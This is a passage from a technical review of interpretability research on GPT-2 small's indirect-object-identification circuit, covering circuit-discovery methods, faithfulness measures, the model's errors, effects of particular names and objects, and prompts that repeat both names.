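The list circuit scores below the corrupted baseline on IOI, but the circuit found on the mixture does as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Direct ablation gave a similar result, except that the mixture circuit was weaker on lists, where it scored 0.46 compared with 0.56 for the list circuit. On IOI, it scored 0.84 compared with 0.82 for the IOI circuit.

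Of the edges in the mixed EAP-IG circuit, 27% are in both single-task circuits, 39% are only in the IOI circuit, 32% are only in the list circuit, and 2% are in neither. The mixed circuit therefore contains about two thirds of the IOI circuit's edges and is just as faithful on IOI. The other third must be dispensable or replaceable, which is how a second mechanism can fit within the same number of edges.

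The mixed circuit was as faithful on IOI as the dedicated circuit even when IOI prompts made up only 40% of the data. At 30%, it was 88% as faithful.

Averages can also hide a failure on some of the prompts. With EAP-IG, the circuit from the pooled ABBA and BABA prompts scores 0.73 on pooled test prompts but only 0.40 on ABBA prompts alone. With direct ablation, the scores are 0.94 and 0.57. Every EAP-IG circuit's score on the pooled prompts is within 0.03 of its score on BABA prompts, although one would expect it to lie about midway between the scores for the two orders. Either the pooled set contains few ABBA prompts or they have little weight in the average, which could happen if corrupting them changes the logit difference much less than corrupting BABA prompts does. In both cases, the pooled score gives almost no information about how well the circuit works on ABBA prompts.

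### Grouping prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before averaging them. For each prompt, they keep the highest-scoring edges that together account for 99% of the total score. They compress this list into 20 numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar prompts. They don't give the algorithm each prompt's form, but for comparisons within a task they set the number of groups to the number of forms.

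In GPT-2 small, prompts with names and prompts with letter labels fell into completely separate groups, and the three-person prompts formed their own group. Most ABBA prompts fell into one group and most BABA prompts into another, while passive prompts were spread over all three groups. In Qwen and Llama, ABBA and BABA prompts shared a group.

This agrees with Franco and colleagues, whose traces also divided by name order in GPT-2 small, but much less clearly in two other models. The agreement is useful because EAP-IG and ACC++ select edges so differently. But the groups don't show that the name orders need separate circuits. For pairs of forms with one-way transfer, circuits from these groups were not consistently better at separating the forms than circuits from random groups.

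### Circuits for single prompts

One could avoid averaging by finding a separate circuit for each prompt. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, tried this with EAP-IG on 1,000 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. With at most 1,000 edges, circuits for single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average. A single circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65%.

The individual circuits did no better than the shared one, though they should have if GPT-2 small used a different mechanism for each prompt. Wu and Barez attribute the individual circuits' poor performance to the scoring method. Gradients are noisy on a single prompt, and scoring each edge separately ignores how edges work together. Averaging over many prompts reduces the influence of edges that score highly only by chance.

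They also found that a circuit from a different IOI prompt could explain a prompt better than its own circuit did. They used this to improve the search. For each prompt, they took nine other prompts from the dataset, found a circuit from each of the ten, and kept whichever was most faithful on the original prompt. Their measure of faithfulness was

1 − |*L*(model) − *L*(circuit)| / |*L*(model) − *L*(corrupted)|,

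with a minimum of 0, where *L* is the logit difference on that prompt. Unlike the normalised ratio, it penalises a circuit for exceeding the model's score as much as for falling short. This search found more faithful circuits than scoring the original prompt alone, at the same number of edges.

The circuits from different prompts had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.3. Two 500-edge circuits with that similarity share about 230 edges, compared with about eight expected by chance. In one example, Wu and Barez compared seven 500-edge circuits: one from the original prompt, five from other prompts, and one from the whole dataset. All seven shared 66 edges, which suggests a common core.

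Another 23 edges were in every circuit except the one from the original prompt. The method can therefore leave an edge out of a prompt's circuit even when the model uses that edge on the prompt.

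## Do particular names and object words change the computation?

Particular names and object words can change how GPT-2 small chooses between the two people, although the published circuit is described as working the same way for all of them. The clearest evidence comes from the model's mistakes. In some of them, heads outside the circuit pass on information about the object or the correct name, which leads the circuit's own heads to copy the wrong name. The model makes such mistakes on less than 1% of the original prompts, and it is less clear how much this information matters when the model answers correctly.

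### The case for interchangeable words

Wang and colleagues proposed a three-step algorithm: find the names, remove any that repeat, and output the one that remains. It works the same way for any pair of names and does not use the place or the object. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) points out that none of the head classes needs the place or the object either.

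Wang and colleagues measured copying scores that support this view. The name movers scored above 95%, and the negative name movers scored 98% when the sign of their output was reversed. The circuit carries the identity of the repeated name in the token signal, but it could use that signal in the same way for every name.

The ability also extends beyond the original word lists. Makelov and colleagues assembled 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, and tested GPT-2 small on prompts built from half of them. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name about 99% of the time. The mean logit difference was about 3.3, close to the 3.56 reported for the original lists.

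However, the copying test assumes that the head attends fully to the name, so it doesn't show whether the head attends to every name equally well, which depends on the name's key. Wang and colleagues did not investigate the name movers' keys, reasoning that IO comes so early in the prompt that its key probably contains little information about the task. An average over many names can also stay high even if a few of them score low.

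### Names that cause more errors

A few names do cause trouble. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, which tested every BABA sentence that the original word lists allow, found that scores were unusually low when the subject was Lisa. With most other names as IO, the mean logit difference for these sentences was about 1.8, roughly half of what Wang and colleagues measured over all their prompts. With five names it was close to zero:

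| IO when Lisa is the subject | Mean logit difference | Standard deviation | Errors expected from a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katie | 0.02 | 1.19 | 49% |
| Alicia | 0.20 | 1.07 | 43% |
| Michelle | 0.21 | 0.94 | 41% |
| Samantha | 0.23 | 1.11 | 42% |
| Lindsay | 0.28 | 0.94 | 38% |
| All names except Katie | 1.82 | 1.35 | 9% |

The last column is an estimate from the mean and standard deviation. By the same estimate, Lisa is the subject in roughly 7% of the model's errors, compared with 1% of all the sentences if each of 100 names appears equally often. Most errors must still involve other subjects.

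These scores don't show that the heads behave differently for Lisa. GPT-2 small has a constant preference for some names over others, such as "John" over "Mary". A similar preference for "Lisa" would lower the logit difference whenever Lisa is the wrong answer, even if every attention head worked as usual. It would also raise the logit difference whenever Lisa is the right answer, but the post doesn't give those scores. Finding out whether a name changes the computation requires examining the model's internals.

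### The circuit corrects most of the model's errors

Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit rarely gives the wrong name on the prompts where the model does, which suggests that its 26 heads don't contain everything that determines the model's choice. They measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model on all 884 prompts that the model gets wrong and on 10,000 of those it gets right.

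They also tested circuits from EAP-IG and two other automated methods. ACDC removes edges one at a time if the model's output barely changes, and Edge Pruning trains a set of switches that turn edges on or off. All three searches aimed to match the model's whole output distribution, so none of them explicitly rewarded the right answer. The results with mean ablation were:

| Circuit | Size | Correct answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
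|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning | About 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |

The published circuit gives the right name on about 750 of the 884 prompts that the model gets wrong. It therefore reproduces far fewer of the model's errors than choosing between the two names at random, which would reproduce half. Even the EAP-IG circuit, which keeps a fifth of the model's edges, reproduces fewer than half.

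Near-ties between the two names' logits explain little of why the published circuit reproduces errors less often than correct answers. A near-tie could make an error hard to reproduce, because any small disturbance would change the answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the errors with correct answers whose logit difference was the same size, to within 0.1 logits. The circuit reproduced 94.9% of these correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors.

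With resample ablation, the circuit reproduces 40.6% of the model's errors, but its agreement with the model drops to 91.2% on prompts the model gets right. The circuit could therefore be reproducing more errors just because it is less accurate overall.

The rarity of errors also matters, because a search that averages over all prompts is likely to drop a component that affects fewer than 1% of them. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, the resulting circuit reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but its agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

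### Adding the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible for the missing errors. They started from the published circuit and considered 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular position, such as S2 or the third token from the end. The search went as follows:

1. Use gradients to estimate which additions would help most.
2. Add the best candidates singly, in pairs and in larger groups, and run each new circuit on all the training prompts.
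3. Keep the additions with the highest score, and repeat.
4. Once the search ends, delete any additions that the circuit can do without.

The score was

error agreement − 8 × (loss of correct agreement beyond 0.5 percentage points) − a small cost for each added head.

They split the prompts so that no pair of names appeared in both the training and validation sets. This prevents the search from succeeding by fitting particular pairs.

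The final circuit has 63 additional nodes, which more than triples its size. On 26,000 held-out prompts, including 225 errors, it did much better than the published circuit:

| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Correct answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| With the 63 selected nodes | 75.1% | 98.93% |
| With random nodes of a similar structure | 17.3% to 41.3%, median 29.3% | Not given |
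| With a constant added to the logit of S | 20.4% | 98.93% |

The last two rows are controls. The random nodes test whether any large addition would help. To some extent it does, since the median random circuit reproduces twice as many errors as the published one, but none of the random circuits comes close to 75.1%. The constant tests whether the selected nodes simply push the circuit towards the wrong name on every prompt. Zhang and colleagues chose its size to produce the same loss of correct answers as the selected nodes, but it reproduced only about 14 more errors, compared with 137 for the selected nodes. The selected nodes must therefore carry information about which prompts the model will get wrong.

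The larger circuit also lost 106 of the correct answers that the published circuit had reproduced, so the net gain is only 31 prompts out of 26,000. On another 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 percentage points, about twice as much as on the first 26,000. With resample ablation, however, the added nodes raised error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%.

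### How an object word can change the answer

Zhang and colleagues traced what the added heads do on the 137 newly reproduced errors. In one of these errors, GPT-2 small completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney".

Some of the added heads read the object, "bone", and their output changes the queries of the S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads then read the repeated name at S2 differently and write a different signal for the name movers, which attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. The published circuit can't reproduce this because mean ablation replaces the output of the object-reading heads with an average over prompts with different objects.

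Two experiments support this account. In one, Zhang and colleagues took the altered part of the S-inhibition heads' output and inserted it into the name movers' queries in the published circuit, without changing their keys or values. The circuit then gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. Its existing name movers can therefore produce the model's mistakes if they receive the altered signal.

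In the other, they tested whether the object was responsible. They ran a second prompt with "snack" in place of the original object and took from it only what the added heads copy from the object's position. They left the rest of the original prompt and those heads' attention weights unchanged. This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the test with the S-inhibition heads' output held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence in these prompts therefore passes through S-inhibition, but the other 39 corrections must depend on a different route.

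This is strong evidence that object words can affect the choice between names, but it doesn't show which property of the objects in these prompts matters. Zhang and colleagues tried only one replacement, "snack", and don't claim to have identified the property. They also don't report how the 137 errors are distributed across names, objects, templates or the two name orders, so the errors could involve many objects or only a few.

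The tests also counted changed answers but did not measure how far the logit difference moved. An object word that lowered the difference slightly on every prompt would cause errors only where it was already small, so the model's accuracy would barely change.

### How a name can be harder to retrieve

The other omitted computation affects the correct name. At the position of IO, the larger circuit includes five heads from the first layer: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10. Two of them, 0.1 and 0.10, are already in the published circuit as duplicate token heads, but only at S2.

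At the IO position, the outputs of these five heads and later MLPs together change the name movers' keys. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, where the right answer is "Katie" and the wrong one is "Vanessa", the changed key makes an ordinary name mover attend less to "Katie" and a negative name mover attend more to it. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, so both changes favour "Vanessa".

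To test this, Zhang and colleagues copied the name movers' keys at IO from the larger circuit into the published one. This change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Copying the keys at either occurrence of the subject's name, or at all the remaining positions, reproduced none. The effect therefore depends on the representation of the correct name, the part of the name movers' input that Wang and colleagues had set aside.

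First-layer heads have only the tokens and their positions as input. In an ABBA prompt, IO is the first name, so at that position these heads can attend to little more than the name and an opening word such as "Then" or "When". Any large difference at that position between two ABBA prompts from the same template must come from the name. In BABA prompts, the heads can also attend to the subject's name and "and".

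Changing the S-inhibition signal alone is enough to produce the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts, and changing the keys alone is enough on 35. These counts add up to 155, so either change is enough on at least 18 prompts.

### Ordinary prompts on which the circuit fails

The circuit can also give the wrong answer when the model is right. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the prompts on which the two differ most. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which compares probabilities for every word in the vocabulary:

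KL = Σ *p*(word) log(*p*(word) / *q*(word)),

where *p* is the model's probability and *q* is the circuit's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the model were certain of "Mary", a divergence of 5 would mean that the circuit gave "Mary" a probability of about 0.7%.

They used resample ablation, with replacement activations from a second prompt that has three different names. They tested a million matched pairs of prompts, which had the same place and object, and a million free pairs, in which these could differ.

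| KL divergence | Matched pairs | Free pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.42 | 5.12 |
| Mean | 0.59 | 5.15 |
| 99th percentile | 2.49 | 9.25 |
| Maximum | 8.83 | 14.64 |

The mean divergence is almost nine times as high for free pairs, which suggests that place and object matter. This doesn't show that the object changes the choice between the names, since the divergence covers every possible next word. On eight of the ten worst free pairs, the circuit's top prediction was "them". Five of those ten pairs used the same second prompt, "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to", for which "them" is a sensible completion. The components outside the circuit seem to have carried over the prediction of a pronoun from that prompt.

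The matched pairs are more informative about names. In all ten of the worst prompts, the correct name had the higher logit in the full model, but the subject's name had the higher logit in the circuit. In one of these prompts, Brandon and Rachel have fun at the garden and Rachel gives a kiss, so the correct name is "Brandon". The logit for "Brandon" is 2.3 higher than the logit for "Rachel" in the model, but more than 6 lower in the circuit.

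uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that romantic objects were common among the worst prompts. Their data contained only eight objects: ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack. A kiss, necklace or ring appears in eight of the ten worst matched pairs, compared with just under four expected by chance. When they grouped all the free pairs by object, "kiss" and "necklace" had especially high divergences at the extreme end of the distribution, though some other objects and combinations of object and place also did badly. They suggest that some components outside the circuit are dormant in ordinary contexts and become active when a romantic object appears.

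Shared names are a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. In four of the ten worst matched pairs, the second prompt contains one of the names from the first. With names drawn at random from a list of about 100, this should happen in only about 6% of pairs. In three of the four, the subject's name is where the correct name should be, so the ablated heads may be supplying the wrong name directly. Both of the basketball prompts in the list are among these four pairs. Setting the four aside strengthens the case for romantic objects, because the other six pairs all involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring.

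Six pairs out of a million are a small sample, and nobody has traced the heads involved as Zhang and colleagues did for the model's errors. But both studies found that heads outside the circuit matter more with some objects than with others. These heads can help the model's predictions or hurt them. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, information from the object produces the wrong name. GPT-2 small gets the romantic prompts right, but the circuit fails on them without the components outside it.

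### Why one study reports an accuracy of 79.7%

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found a much larger effect of an object word in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with eight objects, and the model was correct on only 79.7% of them, while other studies report about 99%. Most of the failures were on prompts in which someone gives "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts and on only 19 of the other 255. Accuracy varied little among the four templates.

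The scoring explains part of the difference. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the sentence and counted it as correct only if the first word was the right name. A continuation that began with "the" or "her" counted as a failure, even if the right name was more probable than the wrong one. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names. Makelov and colleagues scored the same prompts both ways and found that the right name was more probable than the wrong one about 99% of the time, but was the model's top prediction only about 91% of the time. Without "the keys", Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's accuracy is 92.5%, close to that 91%. The stricter scoring therefore explains the fall from 99% to about 92%, and "the keys" explains the rest.

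The failures likely occur because "the keys to" is often followed by a place or thing, as in "the keys to the house". If so, the model is failing to predict any name, rather than choosing the wrong one. The circuit describes only the choice between names, so the effect of "the keys" is not evidence against it.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi at first suspected that GPT-2 small had represented house keys as cryptographic keys, and that this had disrupted the IOI computation. They had used a sparse autoencoder to split the residual stream before layer 8 into 24,576 features, and looked for features that were more active when the model failed. The strongest had a mean activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, and its label on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, refers to encryption keys.

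Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi then tested this explanation, and it did not hold up:

- Removing the feature from every token did not help. The model had answered three of the 45 prompts correctly, and now it answered two.
- A simple classifier could predict failures equally well from the residual stream itself as from the 100 strongest features, so the autoencoder had not isolated anything extra.
- When they generated new prompts with five random seeds, "the keys" always caused failures, at rates from 75% to 93%, but this feature was the strongest in only one of the five sets.

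The feature probably just registers the word "keys". It was active on exactly 45 prompts, the number that contain the word.

They also conclude that the standard IOI objects are not interchangeable, and describe their eight objects as Wang and colleagues' originals. But only one of them, "drink", is among the eight objects in uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's IOI data, and almost all the original templates put "a" before the object, which rules out "the keys". The finding that objects differ is a good reason to check scores for each object in any new set of prompts, but it doesn't affect the original measurements.

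### Gender and frequency of names

There is little direct evidence on whether a name's gender or frequency affects IOI. Makelov and colleagues included gender among the possible labels for their autoencoder features, but a label describes when a feature is active, not how it affects the answer.

The published examples suggest that the gender of the names may matter, which would be worth testing. The five names that scored worst with Lisa are all usually women's names, like Lisa, and so are both pairs in Zhang and colleagues' examples of model errors, Sara with Courtney and Katie with Vanessa. GPT-2 small may be worse at distinguishing similar names. By contrast, all ten of the worst free pairs in uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's study have a woman's name as the right answer and a man's name as the subject, while the second prompts contain only men's names. Components outside the circuit may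 carry gender information that normally helps the model choose, and this help could be lost when that information is replaced with information from an all-male prompt. These few cases were selected because they were extreme, and constant preferences for particular names could explain some of them.

Work on other tasks gives some reason to expect that a name's frequency matters. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023), which studied commonsense reasoning in GPT-2 and two other models, found that the models' final-layer representations of rare names were less similar to one another than those of common names. If representations of rare names also vary more in the layers that feed the name movers, the keys computed from them might be less reliable. However, the study did not cover IOI or individual heads.

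The original prompts are poorly suited to testing whether particular names change the computation. Every name in them is a single token, and GPT-2's vocabulary has single tokens mainly for names that are common in English text. A rarer name usually takes up several tokens, so the model would have to detect that a whole sequence is repeated and then output the right name piece by piece. Replacing the names with letter labels does change which circuit explains the model, but those prompts also repeat the word "Person", so the change may not be due to the names alone.

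## What does the circuit do when both names are repeated?

When both names occur twice, GPT-2 small makes more mistakes but still usually predicts the right name, even though the algorithm attributed to its circuit would have no name left to output. The published circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, because ablating the rest of the model keeps the circuit from detecting one of the two repetitions.

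### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

In one example prompt from Wang and colleagues, John and Mary go to the store, the next sentence is "Mary had a good day", and the last one breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". Both names occur twice, so if GPT-2 small followed the three-step algorithm exactly, it would discard both and favor neither. Its logit difference would average about zero, and it would rank the wrong name higher on about half of such prompts.

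Wang and colleagues wrote these prompts to test whether knowing the circuit helps predict the model's mistakes. They inserted one of five short sentences, such as "Mary was tired" or "Mary enjoyed being with a friend", into their original templates. As a control, they used the same sentences with the subject's name, so "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once.

| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of IO | Wrong name ranked higher |
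|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of S | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the additional sentence does not by itself make the task harder. A third "John" makes the task slightly easier, but a second "Mary" lowers the logit difference by 2.32, which divides the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 10.

Repeating a name lowers the model's preference for it, which supports the part of the published account in which the model detects duplicates. But the model still ranks the right name higher on 76.6% of the prompts, which contradicts another part of that account. The model must have some way of treating the two repeated names differently.

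The test is only modest evidence for the circuit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such simple prompts without knowing the circuit. Other mechanisms that penalise repetition would also cause the drop.

### DoubleIO and TripleIO

A 2024 study examined the circuit's behaviour on two sets of prompts that repeat both names. The subject's name appears twice in both sets. In DoubleIO prompts, the indirect object's name also appears twice before the blank, for example when "Mary was happy" is added between the trip to the store and John's gift. In TripleIO prompts, it appears three times.

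TripleIO prompts help distinguish rules that are hard to tell apart on DoubleIO prompts. The table shows the answer each of three simple rules would produce when Mary is the indirect object. For DoubleIO, the first measured value comes from Wang and colleagues' prompts and the second from the 2024 study.

| Prompts | Mentions of Mary and John | Remove repeated names | Choose the less frequent name | Avoid the last clause's subject | Measured logit difference |
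|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 and 2 | Mary | Mary | Mary | 3.55 |
| Extra S | 1 and 3 | Mary | Mary | Mary | 3.64 |
| DoubleIO | 2 and 2 | No answer | Tie | Mary | 1.23 and 2.118 |
| TripleIO | 3 and 2 | No answer | John | Mary | 1.227 |

None of the rules fits all the results. A model that predicted the less frequent name would score "John" higher on TripleIO prompts, but GPT-2 small still scores "Mary" higher on average. A model that only avoided predicting the subject of the last clause would do equally well on every set, but GPT-2 small does worse with each additional "Mary". The repetition of "John" in the last clause seems to affect its scores more than the earlier repetition of "Mary", though both seem to have an effect.

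The circuit's heads could produce this weighting. Wang and colleagues noticed that when both names are repeated, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Ordinary prompts and the ABC reference prompts contain no second "Mary", so the original analysis did not cover this behaviour.

Earlier patching results can be used to estimate the balance between the signals against "John" and those against "Mary". The logit difference was 3.55 when the S-inhibition heads carried only signals against "John", and −3.16 when they carried only signals against "Mary". A mixture of about 65% "John" signals and 35% "Mary" signals would give the 1.23 that Wang and colleagues measured on the adversarial prompts. This estimate is rough because it uses results from ordinary prompts and assumes that the effects add up linearly. If it is about right, the model could get most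 of the adversarial prompts right without any new mechanism, provided that the S-inhibition heads read more from the second "John" than from the second "Mary".

### Why the circuit does better than the model

The circuit's scores on these prompts are surprising. With everything outside the 26 heads ablated, the logit difference should stay close to the model's if the circuit is faithful. On both sets, it is higher:

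| Prompts | Full model | Unmodified circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.59 |

The model does worse on TripleIO prompts than on DoubleIO prompts, while the circuit does better. The circuit's score on TripleIO prompts is about the same as its score of 3.1 on ordinary prompts, as if the additional mentions of "Mary" were not there.

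The 2024 study named the cause "S2 Hacking". The circuit's nodes are heads at particular token positions, and it includes the duplicate-detecting heads only at S2, the second mention of the subject. This is enough on ordinary prompts, where a name repeats only at S2. On DoubleIO prompts, a name also repeats at the second "Mary", but ablation removes the duplicate-detecting heads' output there.

The study followed the effect through heads 3.0, 5.5, 5.9 and 8.6. In the full model, the heads work as follows:

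1. Head 3.0, a duplicate token head, attends from the second "Mary" to the first one and from the second "John" to the first one. It marks both names as repeats.
2. Heads 5.5 and 5.9, which are induction heads, add a further signal about each repetition.
3. Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, gathers this information at the last token. It passes on evidence against "Mary" as well as evidence against "John", so the two partly cancel.
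4. The name movers therefore favour "Mary" less strongly than usual.

In the unmodified circuit, the first two steps happen only for "John". At the second "Mary", an average replaces each head's output, so the output no longer marks the name as a repeat. Head 8.6 then receives a repeat signal only for "John" and steers the name movers away from "John", as it would on an ordinary prompt.

The experimenters' definition of the circuit thus helps it perform the task. To decide which token is S2, they must know who the subject of the last clause is. An ordinary prompt repeats only the subject's name, so the repetition is enough to identify it. When both names repeat, the experimenters keep duplicate detection at the second "John" and remove it at the second "Mary", which gives the circuit information about which name to avoid. The full model has to determine this from the prompt alone, and sometimes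 fails.

The ablation leaves each word's embedding in place, so head 8.6 could still read the name "Mary" at its second mention. The circuit's high scores suggest that reading the name has little effect once the duplicate signal is gone. This fits the earlier finding that the position signal, which comes mainly from the duplicate token and induction heads, matters more than the token signal.

The circuit doesn't reproduce how close the model's logits for the two names are. On TripleIO prompts, its logit difference is off from the model's by 1.95, about four times the gap of 0.46 on ordinary prompts. Testing only whether the circuit favours the right name would suggest that it generalises very well, because it does better than the model on both sets.

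### Repairing the circuit

The 2024 study then looked for circuits that match the model's behavior more closely on these prompts. The circuits it found keep all 26 heads and add 10 edges into them for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO, which give the heads more information.

| | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|
| Heads kept | 26 of 26 | 26 of 26 |
| Edges added | 10 | 20 |
| Edge overlap with the original circuit | 92% | 85% |
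| Unmodified circuit divided by model | 1.29 | 2.59 |
| Repaired circuit divided by model | About 0.77 | About 0.79 |
| Implied score of the repaired circuit | 1.63 | 0.97 |

(The study's text and table give slightly different ratios for TripleIO.)

On TripleIO prompts, the repair reduces the gap between circuit and model from 1.95 to about 0.26. On DoubleIO prompts, the unmodified circuit scores 0.60 higher than the model, and the repaired one scores about 0.49 lower. The added edges therefore bring the circuit only slightly closer to the model on these prompts, as measured by absolute gap, which Wang and colleagues used.

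The better argument for the DoubleIO repair is that it removes an artificial advantage. Without the repair, the circuit recovers 129% of the model's preference because it can't detect the second "Mary". The repaired circuit recovers only 77% but may describe the computation better. The ratios don't prove this, since a circuit can recover less than 100% either because it now includes the conflict between the two names or because it lacks other parts that help the model. Checking which prompts the circuit gets wrong would help distinguish these explanations, since the model makes many errors on these prompts and a faithful circuit would reproduce them.

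### Does the model really reuse the whole circuit?

The 2024 study concluded that GPT-2 small reuses all the circuit's components and mechanisms on prompts that repeat both names, and adds only some input edges. If so, the same circuit is flexible enough to handle prompts for which its supposed algorithm gives no answer.

The overlap figures are weak evidence for this conclusion because the search began with the old circuit. A search that starts with 26 heads and only adds edges will keep all 26, whether or not the model needs each of them on the new prompts. The edge overlap also depends only on the number of additions. If the original circuit has about 115 edges and none are removed, adding 10 gives an overlap of 92% and adding 20 gives 85%, which are exactly the reported values. These values measure how much the study had to add, but they don't show how many of the old edges it could have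 removed.

The study also ran a fresh path-patching search on the new prompts. This is more informative because path patching starts from the output and measures how much each head contributes, so it could have found different heads. Finding the original heads again is evidence that the model uses them here too. The evidence is strongest for heads with large effects, such as the main name movers. It is weaker for the backup name movers, which contribute little until the main ones are knocked out, and for heads that had only marginal effects on ordinary prompts.

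Rai and colleagues searched for circuits separately on each form of prompt, and their results also support reuse. With direct ablation, the circuits for ordinary prompts and for prompts with an extra sentence about Mary work almost equally well on each other's prompts. The ordinary circuit scores 0.95 on the extra-sentence prompts, with no sign of the overshoot that S2 Hacking produced.

The difference probably comes from two choices in the method. The edges have no token positions, so an edge that detects the second "John" can also detect the second "Mary". The corrupted prompts change only S2, so ablating an early head leaves the information about Mary's repetition intact at her second mention. This doesn't give the circuit an unfair advantage, but it means the test can't show which heads detect her repetition.

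Whether the circuit counts as reused also depends on whether the unit is a head or a head at a particular position. If head 3.0 detects a repeated name at the second "Mary" as well as at S2, a list of heads would not show the change, but under Wang and colleagues' definition the head at the second "Mary" would be a new node. The circuit could therefore keep all 26 heads while using them at new positions and with different signals.

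*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured the reuse of components and of single neurons. It found a circuit for each example of several tasks, including IOI, then formed a consensus circuit from the parts that appeared in at least a given share of the individual circuits. With EAP-IG and a threshold of 85%, the consensus components covered an average of 60.8% of an individual circuit. Coverage fell to 38.5% when a component had to appear in every example's circuit. For single neurons, coverage was below 2% even at a threshold of 75%.

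A model can therefore reuse many of the same whole heads but almost none of the same smaller parts. In the same study, neuron reuse for a Boolean logic task was higher than for most other tasks, but the task depended little on the shared parts. IOI depended on the shared components, but little on the shared neurons. These averages come from several tasks, so they don't give a figure for GPT-2 small on DoubleIO prompts. But they suggest that finding the same 26 heads on two forms of prompt is less remarkable than it sounds, and that each head's importance needs to be tested separately.

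To test the repaired circuits this way, one would remove each head on DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts and compare the effect with that of removing it on ordinary prompts. If removing a head changed nothing on the new prompts, that head would be in the repaired circuit only because the search started with it.

### Head 2.2 and the order of the names

GPT-2 small does better on the new prompts when the indirect object is the first name. The 2024 study connected this with head 2.2, which is biased toward whichever name came first. This bias supports the right answer when "Mary" comes first but the wrong one when "John" does.

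Such a preference for the first name could easily go unnoticed on ordinary prompts, where the position signal against the repeated name is strong and unopposed, so a small preference would rarely change the answer. When both names are repeated, the S-inhibition heads pass on conflicting signals, and a small preference can determine the answer. The preference also cancels out in an average over equal numbers of ABBA and BABA prompts.

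The original description of head 2.2 doesn't explain the finding. It says that head 2.2 is a previous token head, which helps the induction heads detect repeated names. If so, a stronger record of the first name would make its repetition easier to detect, and the S-inhibition heads would then suppress that name. The model would therefore do worse when the indirect object comes first, but it does better. Head 2.2 must either affect the answer by some other route on these prompts or affect the induction heads differently from the original description.

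Head 2.2 appears in both the original and the repaired circuits, so it counts as a reused component. But a head that helps detect the repeated subject on one form of prompt and favours the first name on another contributes differently to the answer, even if it performs the same basic operation each time.

The effect of name order also differs from that in TransformerLens's small set of ordinary prompts, where the logit difference was higher in every pair for BABA, the order that puts the indirect object second. Neither order is always easier for GPT-2 small, because the effect depends on the rest of the prompt.

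### A repetition that hardly matters

A second "Mary" doesn't always hurt the model's performance as much as it did in Wang and colleagues' test. In an experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, the second "Mary" was part of a place name, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". The control prompts used a neutral park name, such as "Cedar Park".

The experiment combined 8 templates with 16 pairs of names, giving 128 matched pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each matched pair differed only in the park's name. This comparison is better controlled than Wang and colleagues' because both prompts describe the same events.

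| | Neutral park name | Park named after IO |
|---|---|---|
| Right name ranked higher | 95.4% | 94.5% |
| Duplicate token heads' attention from the park's name to IO | 0.00 to 0.001 | About 0.53 to 0.57 |

The logit difference fell by an average of 0.23, a tenth of the drop in Wang and colleagues' adversarial prompts. The drop is statistically significant (*p* = 0.0024), with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.08 to 0.38. The change varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.84. If the changes are normally distributed, the logit difference rose in about two pairs out of five.

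The heads' attention may explain this result. The duplicate token heads responded to "Mary" in the park's name about as strongly as they do to a repeated subject, but the S-inhibition heads mostly continued to attend to S2. One didn't shift its attention at all, and two others shifted substantially towards the park's name but still attended clearly more to S2. The name movers still attended mainly to the indirect object.

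Detecting a repeated name therefore does not seem to be enough to suppress it. An S-inhibition head also has to read the signal at the position where the name repeats. In Wang and colleagues' adversarial prompts, the S-inhibition heads do attend to the second "Mary", and the drop is ten times as large.

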